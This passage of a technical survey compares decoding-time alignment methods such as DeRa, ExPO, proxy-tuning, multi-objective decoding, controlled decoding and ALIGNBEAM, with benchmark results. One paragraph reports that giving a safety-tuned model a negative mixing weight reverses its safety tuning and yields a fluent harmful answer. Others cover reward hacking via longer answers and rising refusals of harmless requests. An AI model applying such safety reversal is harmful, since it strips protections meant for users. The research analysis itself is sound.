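The difference is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where both methods return one of the original models. Between those points, the factor multiplying the curvature term c is at most 1/8 in absolute value. Beyond λ = 1, the factor grows quickly, reaching 1 at λ = 2 and 45 at λ = 10. The curvature term itself quadruples when the distance between the models doubles.

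For example, suppose a toy network has one weight w and a logit of w². If training moves w from 1 to 1.1, the logit rises from 1 to 1.21.

| λ | Mixed weight | Logit of the mixed weight | Mixed logits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.1025 | 1.105 | −0.0025 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.42 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 3.10 | 0.90 |

In a real model, the higher-order terms that this expansion leaves out also matter more as λ grows.

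Weight mixing worked in Liu and colleagues' Zephyr-7B test, but they report that it performed worse than mixing logits. They show the MT-Bench scores only in a chart. Rame and colleagues had found the same pattern in image captioning, where mixing the models' predictions beat mixing their weights but doubled the computation needed to run them. These results are consistent with the mathematics behind DeRa, because the proof is about probabilities and applies to mixed weights only as far as they approximate mixed logits. But mixed weights require no extra computation to run, so an operator with many users may accept the loss in quality.

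### Going past the aligned model

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, used the same line between the two models, but only the part beyond the aligned one. Their method, ExPO, computes

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

for some positive α. This equals θ₀ + (1 + α)(θ₁ − θ₀), so ExPO is weight mixing with λ = 1 + α.

The idea came from the observation that models interpolated between an SFT checkpoint and its aligned version usually earn intermediate rewards. Zheng and colleagues suggest treating the aligned model itself as an interpolation between the SFT model and a better one that nobody has trained. Setting α = 0.5, for instance, assumes that training covered two thirds of the distance to that better model. To first order, the extra step changes alignment quality by α times the slope of quality along d, measured at θ₁. ExPO therefore helps if quality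 is still rising in that direction when training stops. Zheng and colleagues think it usually is, because the KL penalty limits how far the model moves and the training signal is sparse and noisy.

The argument about the penalty holds for the training reward. At the optimum of the penalised objective, a small further step changes the reward and the penalty by the same amount, so if the penalty is still growing in that direction, the reward is too. However, because of reward hacking, a higher reward does not necessarily mean better answers.

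Zheng and colleagues tested ExPO on twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each one, they tried α from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept the value that scored best with a reward model that had not been used to train the language model. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, judged by GPT-4, for six of the twelve.

| Model | Win rate | With ExPO | Length-controlled | With ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
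| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 15.4% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 25.7% |
| InternLM2 20B | 36.1% | 46.2% | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| InternLM2 7B | 20.5% | 28.1% | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO | 29.2% | 32.7% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| Starling 7B beta | 26.6% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 10.2% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 14.0% |

All twelve models improved on both measures. The average gain was 4.4 points in the ordinary win rate but only 2.1 points after correcting for length, so about half of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. Zephyr's small gain fits Liu and colleagues' finding that stronger alignment brought that model little further benefit. Gains on MT-Bench were mostly below 0.3, and the largest was 0.37, for the Llama 3 model. An earlier version of the paper reported a gain of 0.66 for InternLM2 7B, but the later version raises that model's starting score from 7.14 to 7.72, which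 reduces the gain to 0.08.

### Training less and extrapolating more

Zheng and colleagues got a more surprising result from partly trained models. They trained Zephyr-style models with DPO on different fractions of the same preference data, then applied ExPO to each. The SFT model had a length-controlled win rate of 8.7%.

| Share of the data | DPO alone | With ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
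| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

The model trained on 20% of the data scored well below the fully trained one before ExPO and 4 points above it afterward. It also scored higher than the fully trained model did with ExPO. The published version, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025), makes this its main claim and says the model was trained for 20% of the steps.

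The extrapolated 20% model outperformed the fully trained one, so the later steps must have moved the weights in a different direction. If training had followed a straight line, extrapolating by the right amount would have reproduced the fully trained model. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models trained for longer learn more of the accidental patterns in the data, such as a preference for longer answers. Preferred answers in their data averaged 319 tokens, against 277 for rejected ones. To test this explanation, they trained models first on the pairs with the largest differences in length. These models earned higher rewards than before but gained less from ExPO. With 10% of the steps, the best α fell from 8 to 0.2, and with 40%, ExPO did not help.

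Answer length also makes the good results harder to interpret. For the 20% model, the best setting was α = 2.5, which raised the average reward from 4.37 to 6.08 but nearly doubled the average answer length, from 294 to 567 tokens. The researchers repeated this experiment with longer training, higher learning rates and different optimisers, and five of the six new models gained from ExPO. Ranking those five and the original by their reward after extrapolation gives the same order as ranking them by length, from 5.06 with 362 tokens to 6.25 with 603. The reward model used to choose α may simply have scored long answers higher. The length-controlled win rates suggest that the improvement was real, but they depend on how well the length correction works for answers twice as long.

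ExPO also amplifies the side effects of alignment. Zheng and colleagues found that where DPO had raised TruthfulQA scores and lowered GSM8K scores, ExPO usually raised TruthfulQA scores further and lowered GSM8K scores further. The effect was generally smaller for the twelve released models, for which they used much lower values of α than for the partly trained ones.

When Zheng and colleagues used a pretrained model as θ₀ and its SFT version as θ₁, extrapolation usually brought no improvement, and some models could no longer end their answers properly. SFT tends to use higher learning rates and more steps than preference training, and it teaches the model a new conversation format, so the weights probably move too far for a first-order argument to hold. Storm-7B, which had been through three rounds of DPO, collapsed even at α = 0.1. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted its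 reward model. A small λ − 1 therefore isn't safe in itself, because the size of the step also depends on how far training moved the weights.

### Extending a reinforcement learning run

Extrapolation has a stronger basis for models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Many recent reasoning models are trained this way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, saved checkpoints throughout training and fitted a straight line to each weight's path. R², the share of a weight's variation that the line accounts for, was near 0.8 for most weights and above 0.7 for over 70% of all weights. For SFT on the same base model, R² values centred on 0.4.

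A weight that moved at random, with no trend, would still have an average R² of about 0.44, because a random path usually ends some distance from where it began. Unlike the RLVR figure, the SFT figure is therefore not evidence of a steady direction. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 13 settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and several training algorithms.

The outputs also changed roughly linearly over training. The researchers measured the log-probability that each checkpoint assigned to every token in reasoning traces written by the base model. Linear fits to these log-probabilities also had R² values near 0.8. Tokens such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "alternatively" became less so. If weights and outputs both change linearly with time, then the outputs change roughly linearly with the weights, and this is the condition for mixing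 weights and mixing logits to give the same result.

Wang and colleagues argue that the paths are straight because the training signal is noisy. The algorithms they studied reward every token in a response according to whether the final answer is right, so a good step in a failed solution counts as bad. Averaged over many responses, these errors cancel and only the most common successful patterns leave a consistent signal. For GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, they prove that if the model stays close to its starting point, the update stays close to one fixed direction, the average direction that makes the initial model's correct answers more likely. The theorem allows more deviation as the model moves further from its start, so even on this account the path should eventually bend. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, accuracy on AIME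 2024 dropped by roughly 30% but the paths remained straight, so a low learning rate doesn't explain the result.

They then used the lines to predict later models, and tested the predictions on mathematics and coding problems.

| What they extended | Result compared with standard training | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same performance | Training 6.1 times as fast |
| Outputs | 4.2% better on average | Gets past the late collapse of training |

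These results don't show which method is better, since the first measures training time and the second measures final performance. The weight method also returned to real training at intervals to correct errors, which limits how far they can build up. Extending the outputs avoids the curvature that comes from pushing weights beyond tested values, and it can start from checkpoints saved before the collapse. That probably explains why it could outperform models that had trained for longer.

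Wang and colleagues also describe work by Yuchen and colleagues (2026), who found that the change in each weight matrix is close to rank 1. A rank-1 change is a single pattern that grows or shrinks as a whole. The rank-1 part accounted for more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning and moved linearly during training, but Yuchen and colleagues did not explain why.

A straight path also lets λ measure the amount of training for models trained without a KL penalty, where it cannot represent a training strength. DeRa extends a line through two models' log-probabilities and rescales the result, so if log-probabilities change by the same amount at every step, mixing the starting model with the checkpoint from step 200 at λ = 3 approximates the model at step 600. This interpretation fails once the path bends, and the partly trained DPO models show that this can happen early in preference training.

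## Steering with other models' outputs

Two models must have the same architecture for a developer to average their weights. Their logits are easier to combine, because models with the same vocabulary score the same tokens, even if they differ in size. A developer can therefore tune a small model with little compute and apply the resulting change in logits to a much larger model.

### Borrowing a small model's tuning

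Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, called this emulated fine-tuning. For each possible next token, they compute

large untuned log-probability + (small tuned log-probability − small untuned log-probability)

and rescale the results into probabilities. The bracket is the small pair's implicit reward for that token. Suppose a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place but doesn't know the right city. The large untuned model knows the facts but might give the year instead. The bracket favours places over years, so adding it to the large model's log-probabilities makes the right city the likeliest answer.

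In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Alisa Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) applied the same sum to logits and called it proxy-tuning. (Tianlin Liu, who developed DeRa, worked separately.) The two methods give the same result because the softmax denominators cancel, as in DeRa's rule.

Write L for the large untuned model's logits, S₀ for the small untuned model's and S₁ for the small tuned model's. With a strength setting λ, the rule is

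softmax[L + λ(S₁ − S₀)]

If the small untuned model replaces the large one, L becomes S₀ and the bracket becomes λS₁ + (1 − λ)S₀, which is DeRa's rule. Tianlin Liu and colleagues point out that the methods have different aims. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning transfer the change made by tuning from one model size to another, usually at λ = 1, while DeRa keeps the model size fixed and varies λ.

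DeRa also has the advantage of returning the aligned model exactly at λ = 1, so a user knows that one setting is right. The transfer to a larger model has no such setting except λ = 0, which leaves the large model unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues note that any tuned model is the optimum for some reward, namely its own log-ratio to the untuned model, so the transfer also works with models tuned without a KL penalty. But this doesn't guarantee that the large model would have learned the same reward from the same data.

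### How much of the tuning transfers

Mitchell and colleagues tested Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon models on 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted factual errors and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied. Combining a large untuned model with a small tuned pair gave nearly 70% of the gain in factuality from using the large tuned model instead of the small one. Combining a small untuned model with a large tuned pair mostly improved helpfulness. These results support the common view that models learn facts mainly in pretraining, and that tuning changes how they respond.

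When GPT-4 fact-checked 100 answers, it agreed with human raters about whether an answer contained any error only 61% of the time. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, so the human raters seem to have been less accurate than GPT-4.

The method runs three models for every token, but two of them are small. Speculative decoding can save time by having the small tuned model draft several tokens, which the other two models then check in a single pass. The software keeps the draft up to the first disagreement with the combined model, so the output is unchanged. With Llama-2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, this raised the speed on the Reddit questions from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second. Drafting works well here because the small tuned model agrees with the combined model on most tokens. DeRa's two models are equally large, so neither can draft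 quickly for the other.

Alisa Liu and colleagues compared proxy-tuning with direct tuning on standard benchmarks. They steered the untuned 70B model with the 7B Llama-2 pair and measured how much this closed the gap between the untuned model and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The last column of the table is calculated from their scores.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned | Gap closed |
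|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM (maths accuracy) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen (toxic answers) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

The paper reports that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap on average. That figure is high partly because the untuned model rarely answers the question, so any model that behaves like an assistant closes most of the gap. By the same measure, the 7B chat model closed about 76% on its own. In maths, where the larger model's ability matters more, proxy-tuning closed only about half the gap.

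The results for programming were weaker still. Steering the 70B model with a 7B code specialist gave a score of 70.7 on CodexEval, against 68.9 for the specialist alone and 89.2 for a directly tuned 70B model. On DS-1000, another programming test, the combination scored 50.6, below the specialist's 53.6. Alisa Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger model's extra general pretraining adds little once the small model has specialised.

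Direct tuning did not give better results on every test. On TruthfulQA's open-ended questions, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned 70B model's answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned chat model, though slightly fewer were informative. Direct tuning may overwrite some knowledge that proxy-tuning leaves intact.

Alisa Liu and colleagues also varied the strength, which they call α, from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA. The share of true answers rose with α, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4. They suggest that stronger tuning makes the model decline to answer more often, which avoids falsehoods without helping the user. So λ can also adjust tuning borrowed from other models, although these experiments don't compare each setting with a large model trained at the corresponding strength.

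### The same transfer for images and video

Flow models generate an image by moving random noise towards a finished picture along a predicted velocity. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, steer a large flow model with

large model's velocity + w · (small aligned velocity − small untuned velocity)

where w plays the part of λ. If the large model is replaced by the small untuned one, this has the same form as DeRaDiff's rule. Xie and colleagues prove that the rule is exact for reweighting the distribution at a single noise level, but it is still an approximation for finished images. It also assumes that the small pair judges the large model's partly formed images correctly.

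In one experiment, a pair of 2.5-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 models steered the 8-billion-parameter version. On GenEval, which checks whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, the large model's overall score rose from 0.68 to 0.90, and its score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.28 to 0.91. The small aligned model scored 0.93 overall, so using it alone would be better if only GenEval mattered. On a measure of human preference, however, the steered large model scored 0.3360, ahead of both the small aligned model (0.3318) and the unsteered large one (0.3072).

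Most scores rose and then fell as w increased from 0.5 to 8, and preference and composition scores usually peaked between 2 and 4. The best strength was therefore often well above the small model's own, but Xie and colleagues had to find it by testing.

### Mixing several rewards

Mixing logits can also balance several rewards, as rewarded soups do by averaging weights, if there is an aligned model for each reward. Tianlin Liu and colleagues extend the derivation of DeRa to N models trained from the same reference model at the same KL strength. The mixed logits are

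(1 − Λ) · reference logits + λ₁ · model 1's logits + … + λ_N · model N's logits

where Λ is the sum of the weights. With two models, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give an even compromise between the rewards. Weights of 1 and 1 apply both rewards at full strength, and the reference model then has a weight of −1. The formula thus controls both the balance between rewards and the overall strength of alignment.

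Mitchell and colleagues had already tried a version of this with two 7B Llama-2 models, one trained for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. As they gradually shifted the weight from one model to the other, GPT-4's ratings showed a smooth trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Applying the same mixtures to the untuned 70B model gave more helpful answers at a given rate of harmful ones.

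If the weights add up to 1, the reference model drops out of the formula and the operator runs only the aligned models. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this multi-objective decoding (MOD) and choose the highest-scoring token at each step. They tested it on Llama-2-7B models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of rewarded soups. Retraining on a mixed reward did better than MOD at balancing harmlessness with humour.

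Unlike soups, MOD also worked with negative weights. Shi and colleagues gave a model tuned for helpfulness a weight of 5 and one tuned for safety a weight of −4, then asked about setting fire to a house. The soup repeated the word "Start", while MOD produced a fluent, harmful answer. Anyone with the logits of a safety-tuned model can therefore reverse its safety tuning without further training.

MOD can also combine models that don't meet the assumptions behind its formula. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7B coding model with two 13B chat models. With most of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a programming test, above the coding model's own 41.7. With equal weights it scored 22.0, below all three models, so an even mixture is not a safe default. Shi and colleagues also warn that MOD's token-by-token approximation, like DeRa's, may reduce quality.

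### Predicting the reward of an unfinished answer

Controlled decoding needs no aligned model. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a separate prefix scorer, which takes a partial answer and estimates its value V, the average reward of the finished answer if the untuned base model writes the rest.

One way to train it is to let the base model write complete answers, obtain the reward r for each, and minimise

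½ · sum over positions t of [V(first t tokens) − r(whole answer)]²

For any opening, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average reward of the answers that share it. Mudgal and colleagues call this version CD-FUDGE, after an earlier method by Yang and Klein. Their own version, CD-Q, replaces r at each position with the scorer's prediction one token later, averaged over the base model's next-token probabilities. It uses the actual reward only at the end of the answer. CD-Q can therefore learn from answers that the base model did not write.

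There are two ways to use the scorer during generation. Tokenwise sampling multiplies each token's base probability by exp(w · V), where V is the scorer's value for the text including that token and w sets the strength. Blockwise sampling has the base model write K alternative blocks of M tokens, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats from there. If the block is as long as the whole answer, this becomes best-of-K, in which the model writes K complete answers and a reward model picks one.

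Mudgal and colleagues compared each method's gain with its KL divergence from the base model, a small PaLM 2 model. When the reward was answer length, blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 matched best-of-K with 50 answers, and both versions of tokenwise sampling beat PPO and DPO. For helpfulness and harmlessness, tokenwise sampling offered little improvement over PPO and DPO. Blockwise sampling did much better but fell short of best-of-K. The scorers scored the preferred answer higher in about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them, so poor predictions probably account for some of the shortfall.

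A scorer trained with one model can be reused with another. A scorer trained with the smallest PaLM 2 model steered larger versions about as well as best-of-K did. It also worked on top of a DPO model, where K = 8 gave a similar result to K = 32 on the base model.

The choice between DeRa and controlled decoding depends largely on what a developer already has. DeRa needs an aligned checkpoint, while controlled decoding needs a reward and a trained scorer but can leave the language model untuned. A new reward would require training a new scorer for controlled decoding or a new aligned model for DeRa.

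### Does looking ahead correct DeRa's error?

DeRa's per-token rule leaves out a factor for what may follow each token. The scorer that Mudgal and colleagues use in controlled decoding looks ahead, but its value does not supply the missing factor. Each method multiplies a token's reference probability by the factor shown in the table and then rescales. The averages in the table are over the reference model's possible continuations after that token. The factor for DeRa is for an optimal aligned model, and the factor for controlled decoding is for a perfect scorer with w = λ/β.

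The last three columns show the rules applied to the earlier two-token example, using its implicit reward. The two models assign the same probabilities after A, but after B the aligned model favours an option to which the reference model gives a probability of only 10%.

| Rule | Factor | Chance of A, λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mixture | average of exp(λr/β) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
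| DeRa | [average of exp(r/β)]^λ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Controlled decoding, tokenwise | exp(λ · average of r/β) | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

DeRa does look ahead, because an aligned model's token probabilities already reflect where each token leads. But they reflect this at the training strength, and DeRa scales that result rather than recalculating it at the new strength. At λ = 2 in this example, controlled decoding makes a larger error than DeRa and moves in the opposite direction from the exact mixture. The reference model would usually choose the poor option after B, so the average reward is low and the scorer steers away from B. A steered model that chose B would go on to pick the good option, but the average doesn't include the effect of this later steering.

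Mudgal and colleagues state that their tokenwise objective is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF, so the scorer isn't failing at its own task. To correct DeRa, a scorer would have to predict the average of exp(λr/β), which changes with λ. A scorer that predicts the plain average reward works at every strength because that average doesn't depend on λ. The problem is probably smaller with blockwise sampling, because more of each answer is already written when the scorer compares two blocks. This fits the finding that shorter blocks generally gave worse results.

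### Guidance from an unrelated model

All the methods that mix logits need a shared vocabulary, which usually means models from the same family. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) remove this requirement in ALIGNBEAM, a method for making specialised models refuse harmful requests. At each step, the software takes the 50 likeliest next tokens from a small safe model, converts them to text and looks up the matching tokens in the specialist's vocabulary. For each match, it computes

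α · safe model's probability + (1 − α) · specialist's probability

and rescales. By default it drops tokens with no single match, which are about 12% of the total for models from different families. It mixes only the opening tokens, usually six. The specialist then finishes three candidate answers alone, and another small model picks the safest.

α is not equivalent to λ. The formula averages probabilities, so it cannot extrapolate, and even at α = 0 the specialist can choose only from the safe model's candidates. It also borrows the safe model's predictions as a whole, without subtracting those of an untuned version.

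Across five models, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on the harmful requests in AdvBench. On WildJailbreak, a set of more elaborate attacks, it rose by only 1.5 points to 21.0%. Refusals of harmless requests rose too, from 10% to 26% on one test of Llama-3.1-8B. Maths accuracy fell by 0.4 points, though in a test that used one candidate answer instead of three. Generation took about twice as long with one candidate and five times as long with three.

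The increase in refusals seems to overstate the gain in safety, though Chawla and colleagues call it a lower bound. In their own figures, the unaided Llama model refused only 16.9% of harmful requests, yet official judges rated 49.1% of its responses harmless, often because they were incoherent. The improvement would therefore be smaller if measured by harmful answers.

In a test on the same Llama model, mixing only the first three tokens raised refusals on AdvBench from 30.4% to 92.7%. If other alignment behaviour also depends on an answer's opening, DeRa could avoid much of its extra computation by running both models only at the start. This seems less likely to work for maths, where later steps also matter.

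Guidance from another model can also hurt performance. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested an existing method, Nudging, on nine models and six benchmarks. In Nudging, a small aligned model supplies the next token whenever the untuned model's most likely token has a probability below 0.4. Llama's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 11% to 59% with help from a small Gemma model, but only to 27% with a small Qwen model. Other pairs did worse than the untuned model alone. The overlap between the two models' likely tokens did not predict the outcome.

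On three of the benchmarks, pairs in which the guide intervened more often tended to do worse, particularly when it intervened on more than about 20% of tokens. Limiting interventions to 15% made the maths results even worse, so frequent intervention seems to be more a sign of a poorly matched pair than the cause of its poor results. A developer could use the intervention rate as a quick warning sign before running a full test.

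Gan and colleagues propose BlendIn, which averages the two models' probabilities at uncertain tokens and gives more weight to the more confident model. They report improvements of up to 50%, but that figure reflects a rise from 10 to 15 successes on 100 safety prompts. On the full test sets, no pair improved by more than two percentage points, and the differences were within the margin of error. The safety scores also don't match between the two tests. With the same Nudging method, one pair scored 0.10 on the supposedly random sample of 100 prompts and 0.90 on the full set, so the researchers must have scored or sampled the answers differently.

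These failures may not occur with proxy-tuning or DeRa. Nudging inserts tokens chosen by the guide model, including its factual mistakes. Proxy-tuning instead subtracts the small untuned model's logits from the small tuned model's, which cancels many of the errors the two share. Gan and colleagues did not test this kind of guidance.
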